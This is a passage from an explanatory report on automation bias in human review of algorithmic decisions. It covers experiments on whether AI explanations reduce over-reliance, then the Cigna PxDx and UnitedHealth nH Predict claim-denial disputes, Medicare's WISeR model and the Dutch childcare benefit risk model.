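The evidence on the causes of automation bias comes mostly from outside benefit and claims offices. Of the 35 experiments in the review, 11 concern healthcare and only three concern public administration: the Dutch study, one with 124 police officers, and one in which participants judged a defendant's guilt. None concerns insurance claims or decisions on benefits. Romeo and Conti describe the experiments without combining them into an overall estimate, and they exclude conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

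Expertise is the best-supported protection against wrong advice, but it is only partial. In a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers of mammograms from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. Training in the specific task also seems to matter. Among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The need for task-specific training may explain why years of experience helped the SNAP caseworkers so little, as they spread their time over many programmes. In the experiment closest to an assessor's work, 40 university students evaluated loan applications, and those given background knowledge about lending relied less on the model's wrong predictions.

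Workload and time pressure appear to make people more likely to follow machine advice, but there is little direct evidence. In one experiment, 40 participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities. They relied more on the AI system's answer when they had less time to decide, and more on their own judgement when they had longer to study the problem before seeing that answer. Another experiment, which measured brain activity during harder decisions, had only 23 participants. It is reasonable to expect the same of a claims handler with a long queue, but these experiments do not show how large the effect would be.

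Explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias, and several experiments with professionals suggest that they can increase it. In one, 92 radiologists saw heatmaps of the mammogram areas that had influenced an AI system. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the system was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. In another, 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with a model's help, and very simple explanations misled them most when the model was wrong. Adding detail is not a simple fix, because complex explanations made deciding take more mental effort in an experiment on personnel selection with 1,403 participants.

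People may also accept a recommendation because it agrees with what they already think. The police officers in the review did not generally defer to an algorithm, but they followed its recommendations more readily when these matched their own judgement. Romeo and Conti group this result with the Dutch study, though their summary of that study reports selective adherence among citizens and omits its reversal among civil servants. If professionals mostly accept advice that confirms their own view, an algorithm will seldom correct their mistakes, and they will seldom notice when it makes the same ones.

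In an experiment, 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Participants checked more carefully after being warned that the system could make mistakes, but emphasising that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked.

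## Laboratory experiments on when an explanation exposes an error

If careful checking leads to better decisions, an explanation should help most when it makes checking easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) and got results unusually favourable to explanations.

The 731 participants in the five studies saw mazes with four possible exits and had to pick the one that the path from the start reached. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a participant could catch the error by checking whether the route crossed a wall,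 without solving the maze.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people do not inevitably defer to machines, but accept wrong advice when checking it seems more trouble than it is worth. In their account, people subconsciously weigh the effort of solving the task alone or checking the suggestion against the ease of accepting it. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than deciding alone, and if a right answer matters enough to justify the effort.

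They give no formula, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose a recommendation is right with probability *p*, accepting a wrong one costs the assessor *L*, and a check costs *c* and always finds the error. Checking then pays when

$$(1-p)L>c$$

In an invented example, a model is wrong on 15% of an insurer's claims, and each wrong decision takes the claims handler 40 minutes to redo. Accepting recommendations unchecked therefore leads to an average of 6 minutes of rework per claim. Checking makes sense if it means opening one attachment, which takes a minute, but not if it means rereading the whole file, which takes 15 minutes. This calculation counts only the handler's time. If a claim is wrongly refused, a household may have to pay for a new floor itself, while the handler may have no rework unless the policyholder appeals.

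The table gives the main results of the maze studies. The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. A larger estimate means a bigger drop in over-reliance, and an interval that includes zero means the data do not clearly show a drop.

| Comparison | Drop in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route or no explanation, small maze (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
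| Drawn route or no explanation, medium maze (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawn route or no explanation, large maze (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route or written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn route or written directions, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per right answer, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The drawn route clearly helped only in the largest mazes, which take the most effort to solve, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones too. Written directions ("left, up, right") describe the same kind of route but take more work to follow, and participants who got them over-relied about as much as those who got no explanation. A higher bonus also made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions, as the account predicts.

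In a small exploratory study with large mazes, the suggested route turned blue after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the fifth study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

This account could explain why many other experiments found no benefit. If an AI system estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists a figure for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the total. But mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with visible proof that it was wrong, and a route that crossed no walls proved the suggestion right, whereas few explanations in a claims office could prove either.

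### A missing invoice and a postcode

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify that the model is correct, according to the summary by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024). For an assessor, an explanation is verifiable if it lets them check the recommendation against the case file with less effort than deciding the case afresh.

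The missing invoice in the burst-pipe claim is a reason of this kind, because the handler can find the invoice among the attachments and see that the recommendation rests on a false entry. Suppose instead that the main reason is the policyholder's postcode, which adds 12 points to the score. The handler can confirm the postcode in seconds, but nothing in the file shows whether a pattern in past claims from that area is relevant to this pipe. The handler then has to trust the model's score or assess the claim independently.

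The same SHAP software could produce both reasons, so whether an assessor can verify an explanation depends less on the method than on what the reason refers to and what the file contains. Even the invoice is a weaker check than the route through the maze, because it disproves one reason for refusal without proving that the claim is valid; the policyholder may still have asked for too much.

### Effort and ambiguity

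The maze results suggest that explanations help with hard decisions. In an experiment with 200 people, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for decisions that were hard in a different way.

Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They all saw a model's prediction, which was right about 74% of the time. Roughly half also saw LIME's explanation, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

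The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the model. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d=1-\frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

When everyone agrees, *d* is 0. When people guess at random among the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 1. For the 14 biographies that the model got wrong, *d* ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where only 47% did.

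On the easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted the wrong prediction less often than those who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have made people slightly more likely to accept it. The published coefficients imply that the effect reverses at a difficulty of about 0.5, where about 60% of people agree on an answer.

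The reversal is uncertain. The effect of the highlights changed significantly with difficulty (*p* = 0.039), but the researchers found no significant difference between the two displays within the easy, medium or hard group. When they measured how often people chose the right profession, the benefit faded on hard biographies but did not reverse. At every level of difficulty, people did worse with a wrong prediction than with none, whether or not they saw highlights.

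A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer and anyone can recognise a wall. An ambiguous biography is hard because it fits several professions, even though it takes no longer to read than a clear one. Highlighted words can help a reader who already has a good idea of the answer and notices that the model has relied on something irrelevant, but a reader torn between two professions has nothing to compare the highlights with.

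A claim can be hard to assess because the evidence is hard to find or because it is hard to judge. Finding one receipt in a 200-page file takes a lot of work but little judgment, so an explanation that gives the page number could save most of that work. Deciding whether a policyholder took reasonable care of an old pipe may involve only two pages, but a list of influential features is unlikely to settle the question. If most claims in an insurer's review band are of the second kind, its assessors will see explanations mainly on the claims where explanations help least.

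### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Written reasons can mislead even people with relevant training. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 questions each about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each was to be right. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without written reasons, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

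Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points on the right drug. When GPT-4o was right, reasons raised the students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, reasons lowered their accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%. Since GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, the net effect was a gain:

$$0.73\times6.3-0.27\times4.9\approx3.3\text{ points}$$

As in the earlier arithmetic of merely persuasive explanations, overall accuracy rose although the students did worse when the model was wrong. (The abstract of what appears to be an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives changes of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would make the net gain only 1.9 points. However, the draft's own table of results has the same figures as the later version.)

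The effect depended on what the students had thought at first:

| Student's first answer | GPT-4o's recommendation | Final accuracy without reasons | Final accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The third row matters most for human review, because these students started with the right answer and only had to keep it. According to the draft, they put about 80% of their points on the right drug before seeing any advice. That share fell to 36% after a wrong recommendation without reasons, and to 21% after one with reasons. Reasons for wrong advice also led students to concentrate their points on fewer drugs, so they became more certain as well as less accurate.

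One explanation in the experiment listed a 68-year-old patient's cholesterol and triglyceride readings before recommending a drug. A student could check every reading against the case description, but that would not settle which drug to prefer, because the choice depends on medical knowledge not in the description. Similarly, a claims model might produce the explanation that the photographs show old water stains and the policy does not cover gradual leaks. The handler can confirm both statements and still not know whether this pipe leaked slowly or burst.

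Some students saw GPT-4o's two most likely answers with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected this to protect them, but when the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered their accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. The researchers conclude that reasons turn expressed doubt into false certainty, but the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. The percentages may still have helped, since among students who saw reasons when GPT-4o was wrong, those who also saw percentages answered correctly 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation.

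An accurate explanation can make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an imperfect AI system, and they relied on it too much when it gave written explanations. Correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with the system when it was wrong, and explanations with many mistakes made their performance worse when it was right. Someone who judges a recommendation by the accuracy of its stated reasons will go wrong in both situations.

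Professional knowledge seems to offer some protection. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from images. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI diagnosis was right, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% without one. Lay people often became more confident in either case.

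The doctors were harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The same effect could help a claims handler recognise which cases to escalate, even if the explanation did not improve the handler's own decisions.

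Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. Participants saw a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. With written explanations, they followed correct verdicts 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

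Overall accuracy rose by about three points, but participants showed no sign of having become better at spotting errors. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better by accepting every verdict. Participants received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to check carefully. Fixed payment cannot fully explain such results, though, because wrong advice also misled the medical students, who earned more for accurate answers.

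Half the participants in the car experiment also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the overall verdict more often. They treated agreement as a sign of accuracy, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Disagreement did not make participants more careful. Participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not. An insurer's display showing that a photo check and a paperwork check both pointed to refusal could have the same effect, unless agreement between the checks did predict accuracy.

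### Knowledge that only the assessor has

A claims handler may learn on the phone that a policyholder filed late because he was in hospital, while the model's input shows only that the claim was late. Using such information well is a large part of what an insurer wants from human review, and showing handlers the model's reasoning may make this harder.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI system had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI system did not have this rating. Participants made their own decision on each candidate before they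 saw the AI system's recommendation, which came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning.

When participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI system on 77.3% of candidates if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Shortening the reasoning therefore did little to reduce agreement. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

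Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out human knowledge. The evidence for higher agreement with the AI system is clear, but the smaller gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because they compare each group with its own earlier performance. In the first half, when the system had the same information as participants and judged better than they did, reasoning made them a little more likely to follow it. If this raised their accuracy, they had less room to improve later. Participants shown the reasoning also kept most of the benefit of the extra rating, so the reasoning reduced their use of the rating but did not prevent it.

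The same could happen in the burst-pipe case. The handler knows about the hospital stay, but the screen shows a fluent explanation of why late claims are suspicious. Every sentence may be true of late claims in general. The handler has to remember that the one fact that explains this delay is missing, and give it enough weight to overrule the explanation.

### Relevant reasons from a biased model

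Some errors can't be seen in any single case. A model's decisions can be unfair to a group of people even when the explanation for each decision looks sensible.

In a 2024 paper, Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas at Austin and her colleagues examined how explanations affect suspicions of bias. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes the experiment. An AI system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the profession, while others saw ones that highlighted words related to gender.

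Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the prediction when the highlighted words concerned gender. These overrides were no more accurate than the others, and neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than they were without one. Participants who saw only relevant words often assumed that the system had no gender bias and were less inclined to override it. The explanations seem to have changed whether people suspected the system without helping them find its errors.

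Relevant features are weak evidence of fairness because they can be proxies for something else. In an invented example, late filing always adds 25 points to a claim's risk score. Ten per cent of policyholders who are fluent in the insurer's language file late, compared with 30% of those who need a translator. This alone makes the second group's average score 5 points higher, since 25 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 5. But the display will show only late filing, which seems relevant to any claim. If the delays come from waiting for a translation, they are weak evidence of fraud.

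If the explanation lists a postcode, the assessor at least has a reason to worry. Removing the postcode from the display or the model could make assessors less suspicious while leaving much of the same information in the remaining features. Either way, an assessor who sees one file at a time cannot detect the pattern, so the insurer has to compare scores and errors across groups of claimants to find it.

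### Showing the evidence

If written reasons can persuade without being checkable, a display could show the assessor the evidence itself. Gosciak and colleagues similarly suggested showing benefit caseworkers the policy passage behind a chatbot's answer.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment with 208 people recruited online. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain the system was, as a percentage. They could also open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group got written reasons for the verdict, another got them for the system's certainty or doubt, and a third got neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

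Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People given written reasons used the documents less often, but turned to them when the reasons seemed inadequate or flawed. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its reasons, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Checking the documents when a reason seems flawed is sensible, but it doesn't catch wrong reasons that seem sound.

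Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the results cannot show whether access to evidence helped people catch more errors. The researchers also asked participants what they found useful, but the answers don't show what improved their decisions. In the first trial sessions before the experiment, the researchers asked people to judge the claims themselves and set no time limit. Participants often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI system, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its output. When the evidence is short and easy to reach, people may use it to decide for themselves.

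How easy it is to check the evidence probably matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In a claims office, a line reading "see policy terms" would leave the handler to find the relevant clause. Showing the clause on flood damage beside the photograph it supposedly applies to would make a mismatch much easier to notice. The insurer would still have to check that the software had not selected only the passages that support its recommendation.

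### What a laboratory task leaves out

In most of these experiments, the AI system was wrong on between a fifth and just over a quarter of cases. Assessors may see errors far less often, which gives them less reason to check. In the earlier example, lowering the error rate from 15% to 2% would cut the average time lost per unchecked recommendation from 6 minutes to 48 seconds. Even spending a minute on an attachment would then take the handler more time than it saved, although each of the few people whose claims were wrongly refused would lose as much as before. None of the experiments tested how well people keep checking after weeks of mostly good advice.

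Disagreeing with a model also requires more effort at work than in a laboratory, where it usually takes one click. A handler who overrides a recommendation may have to write a justification, as the Swedish caseworkers sometimes did, or persuade a manager. If accepting a recommendation requires no justification, the office has made it easier to leave an error alone than to correct it, even after someone has noticed it.

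Laboratory participants usually have everything they need on one screen. A claims handler may have to ring a plumber and wait two days for a reply, so a reason that is easy to check in principle can be slow to check in practice. The evidence in a claim can also be false, unlike the walls of a maze in an experiment. If a policyholder forges an invoice, an explanation can direct the handler to the right attachment without revealing the forgery.

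## Health-insurance claims in the United States: Cigna, UnitedHealth and Medicare

Claims handlers can check a reason against the file only if they have time to open it. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this. Journalists and patients say this review was often a formality at two of the largest insurers.

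### Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. When a physician bills for a listed procedure, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if they match and sends the claim to a medical director if they don't.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, investigated the system using internal Cigna records and interviews with former employees. They reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors signed the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

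The former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records. Two former doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The mismatch itself was the only reason for a refusal, but patients were told by letter that the care was not "medically necessary".

The mismatch is a completely faithful explanation, because it is how the software reached its result. But it doesn't show whether the list has a gap or the physician entered the wrong code, which are the errors a doctor could catch by reading the file.

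One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain, and the test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that the story omits the diagnosis codes van Terheyden's physician submitted, so the coding may have been at fault. It adds that many insurers and Medicare have similar rules about which diagnoses justify a test.

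Cigna disputes the reporting. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay physicians faster. On its website, Cigna says that the system covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that medical directors review the mismatches. Patients have already had the treatment by then, and their physicians can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna says the process involves no artificial intelligence or even algorithms, though comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. It also says that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims.

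Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 refusals were the 6% that Cigna did not pay automatically, the system handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Cigna and ProPublica disagree about what a medical director does with a mismatch. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

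An internal presentation from 2014 suggests why Cigna would want these reviews to be quick. Cigna was considering adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, which it later did. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At those prices, refusing the test would save money only if Cigna skipped the ordinary review.

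Patients are suing Cigna in California over PxDx. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a judge let some of their claims proceed in March 2025 because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

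### The time available for each case

If *R* reviewers each work *H* minutes a day and have *N* cases to decide between them, the average time available for a case is

$$t=\frac{RH}{N}$$

One Cigna medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,025 a day assuming 40 working days. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a day's refusals took about an hour. The number of claims did not require that speed, but even an eight-hour day with no other work would have allowed only 9.5 seconds for each, too little time to read anything.

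Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 refusals. If opening a patient's file and reading the relevant notes takes five minutes, reviewing the refusals properly would have taken 25,000 hours, enough work to occupy 78 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, whose team created the system at Cigna, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

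If a doctor has less time than it takes to open the patient's file, the decision can depend only on what is on the screen. Suppose two patients have the same test and the same diagnosis code, but one patient's notes describe months of bone pain and the other's describe a routine check-up. The two claims look identical on the screen, so the doctor has no basis for deciding them differently. The doctor could learn from an explanation that the notes matter, but not what is in them. A mistake on the screen, such as a diagnosis that obviously calls for the test, takes less time to notice, but at 250 words a minute a doctor can read only five words in 1.2 seconds.

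An explanation can shorten a check, for example by linking to the right line of the notes. If each check took 30 seconds instead of five minutes, one doctor could check 960 claims a day, still less than a third of 3,025.

An average of 1.2 seconds per file can also hide variation. A doctor could read a few files, which an explanation might help choose, and sign the rest unread. But if each reading took five minutes, the doctor could read at most one file in 250. Requiring a doctor to make the decision, as California does, therefore protects patients only if the insurer also gives the doctor enough time.

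### UnitedHealth's forecast of how long care should last

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the forecasts to cut off care. According to their complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients to estimate a length of stay and a discharge date.

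Medicare pays for a nursing-home stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled care every day. Even an accurate forecast of this kind does not show whether a particular patient still needs that care. Suppose that half of similar patients leave within 17 days. A patient who still cannot stand on day 18 may belong to the other half. A list of the features behind the forecast would not help, because it would describe similar patients instead of this one's progress.

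The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told its staff to follow the forecasts strictly, disciplined or fired those who did not, and barred employees from sharing the reports with patients or their doctors. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, says that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast length.

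A target like this would leave very little room for judgement. Suppose an employee has 20 patients, each with a forecast stay of 20 days, for a total of 400 days. If the target applies to the total, it can be off by only four days. If one patient then needs ten extra days, the others have to leave a combined six days early. If the target applies to each patient separately, each stay can be off by less than five hours. The employee might see that a forecast was wrong and still face a penalty for acting on it, so a better explanation would make no difference.

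UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning tool and that doctors make the coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. When they cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information.

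That is about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a medical director would have 29 minutes per case. At three referrals a day, the director would have just under ten. These referral rates are hypothetical, but either would leave time to open a file, unlike the review pace reported at Cigna. Pressure on the coordinators could still affect which patients they referred and when.

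No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two contract claims continue because they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines care coordinators and medical directors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) defers to later in the case the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

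The order also cites a 2024 report by Senate investigators, who found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a finding rather than an allegation, but it does not show that the extra refusals were wrong. It also does not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures, which UnitedHealthcare introduced at the same time.

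UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations in September 2026, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court has not yet certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others.

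### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

*Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of claim denials are overturned on appeal. This claim is the source of the 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

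Suppose the insurer refuses 100,000 requests. On the plaintiffs' figures, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 refusals. If *a* is the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong, the overall error rate is

$$e=ar+(1-a)u=0.0018+0.998u$$

This assumes that every reversal corrected an error. Even so, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on *u*, which cannot be determined from the appeals.

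People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, because patients have little reason to fight a refusal that their physician thinks is reasonable. That would make the true error rate lower than 90%. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so a low appeal rate is no evidence that the refusals were right.

A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was wrong on the information available at the time, because the physician may have sent new records. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches the late stages, to prevent patients from completing the process. If so, some reversals were tactical and are weak evidence of whether the original refusals were correct.

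Appeals are more informative when more people make them. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed at least 300,000 refusals, or nearly 10% of the total, which is a rough lower limit on the share that should not have stood. To estimate the full error rate, an insurer or regulator would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

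### Medicare's WISeR model

The government's own Medicare insurance has traditionally left most treatment decisions to physicians. In 2023 it carried out fewer than 400,000 prior-authorisation reviews, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial of wider prior authorisation to begin in January 2026.

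The plan covers six states and a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for these services. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

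CMS planned to pay the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for performance on measures such as decision speed and the experience of patients and providers. This gives a company a financial interest in refusals, even if its clinicians earn a fixed salary.

Suppose a company receives 10% of averted spending and reviews a request for a $20,000 implant. It earns $2,000 if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves it. A clinician paid $150 an hour is inclined to refuse but could spend another 20 minutes on the file, at a cost of $50. If the clinician then finds that the patient qualifies and approves the request, the company has spent $50 and forgone the $2,000. The adjustment for performance could offset this incentive, but only if it penalises wrongful refusals heavily enough.

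A wrongful refusal initially saves Medicare as much as a correct one, so the savings from WISeR cannot show whether the clinical review works. An evaluation would also need to measure how often clinicians overrule the software, how long they spend on each case, and what happens to patients whose requests they refuse.

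## Welfare applications in the Netherlands

Two Dutch systems for checking benefit applications differed in how much reviewers knew about why an application was flagged. Staff at the national tax authority reviewed childcare benefit applications without knowing why a model had selected them. That system became part of a scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021, and may have made the civil servants in the teacher experiment wary of algorithms. Amsterdam later built a model for welfare applications that was simple enough to show which data lay behind each flag, but abandoned it after a pilot.

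### How the childcare model chose applications

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for parents with low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake in an application can leave a family with a large debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits department used a "risk-classification model" to pick out applications for childcare and rent benefits that were likely to contain mistakes. Much of what is known about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

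The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. In a letter to parliament, the junior minister responsible for benefits also lists income, benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent has a partner (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. More than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

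Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. The department's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk, so non-citizens presumably got the 8. Nationality could not produce a high score by itself, and Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. According to the minister's letter, the department included the indicator because a gang had recently claimed benefits in the names of people it brought over from Bulgaria, and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from non-citizens. The department dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

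The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, partly because the department could have used a less intrusive method. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it racial profiling. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejects this, because the answer to the citizenship question changed an applicant's score.

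### Reviewing a file without knowing why

Each month, before payments went out, the model scored all the draft decisions and the department sent those with the highest scores to staff for review. The number sent depended on how many reviewers were available. Over the whole period, reviewers received about 26,000 childcare applications, roughly 325 a month. New applicants got no money until the review was finished, which sometimes took months.

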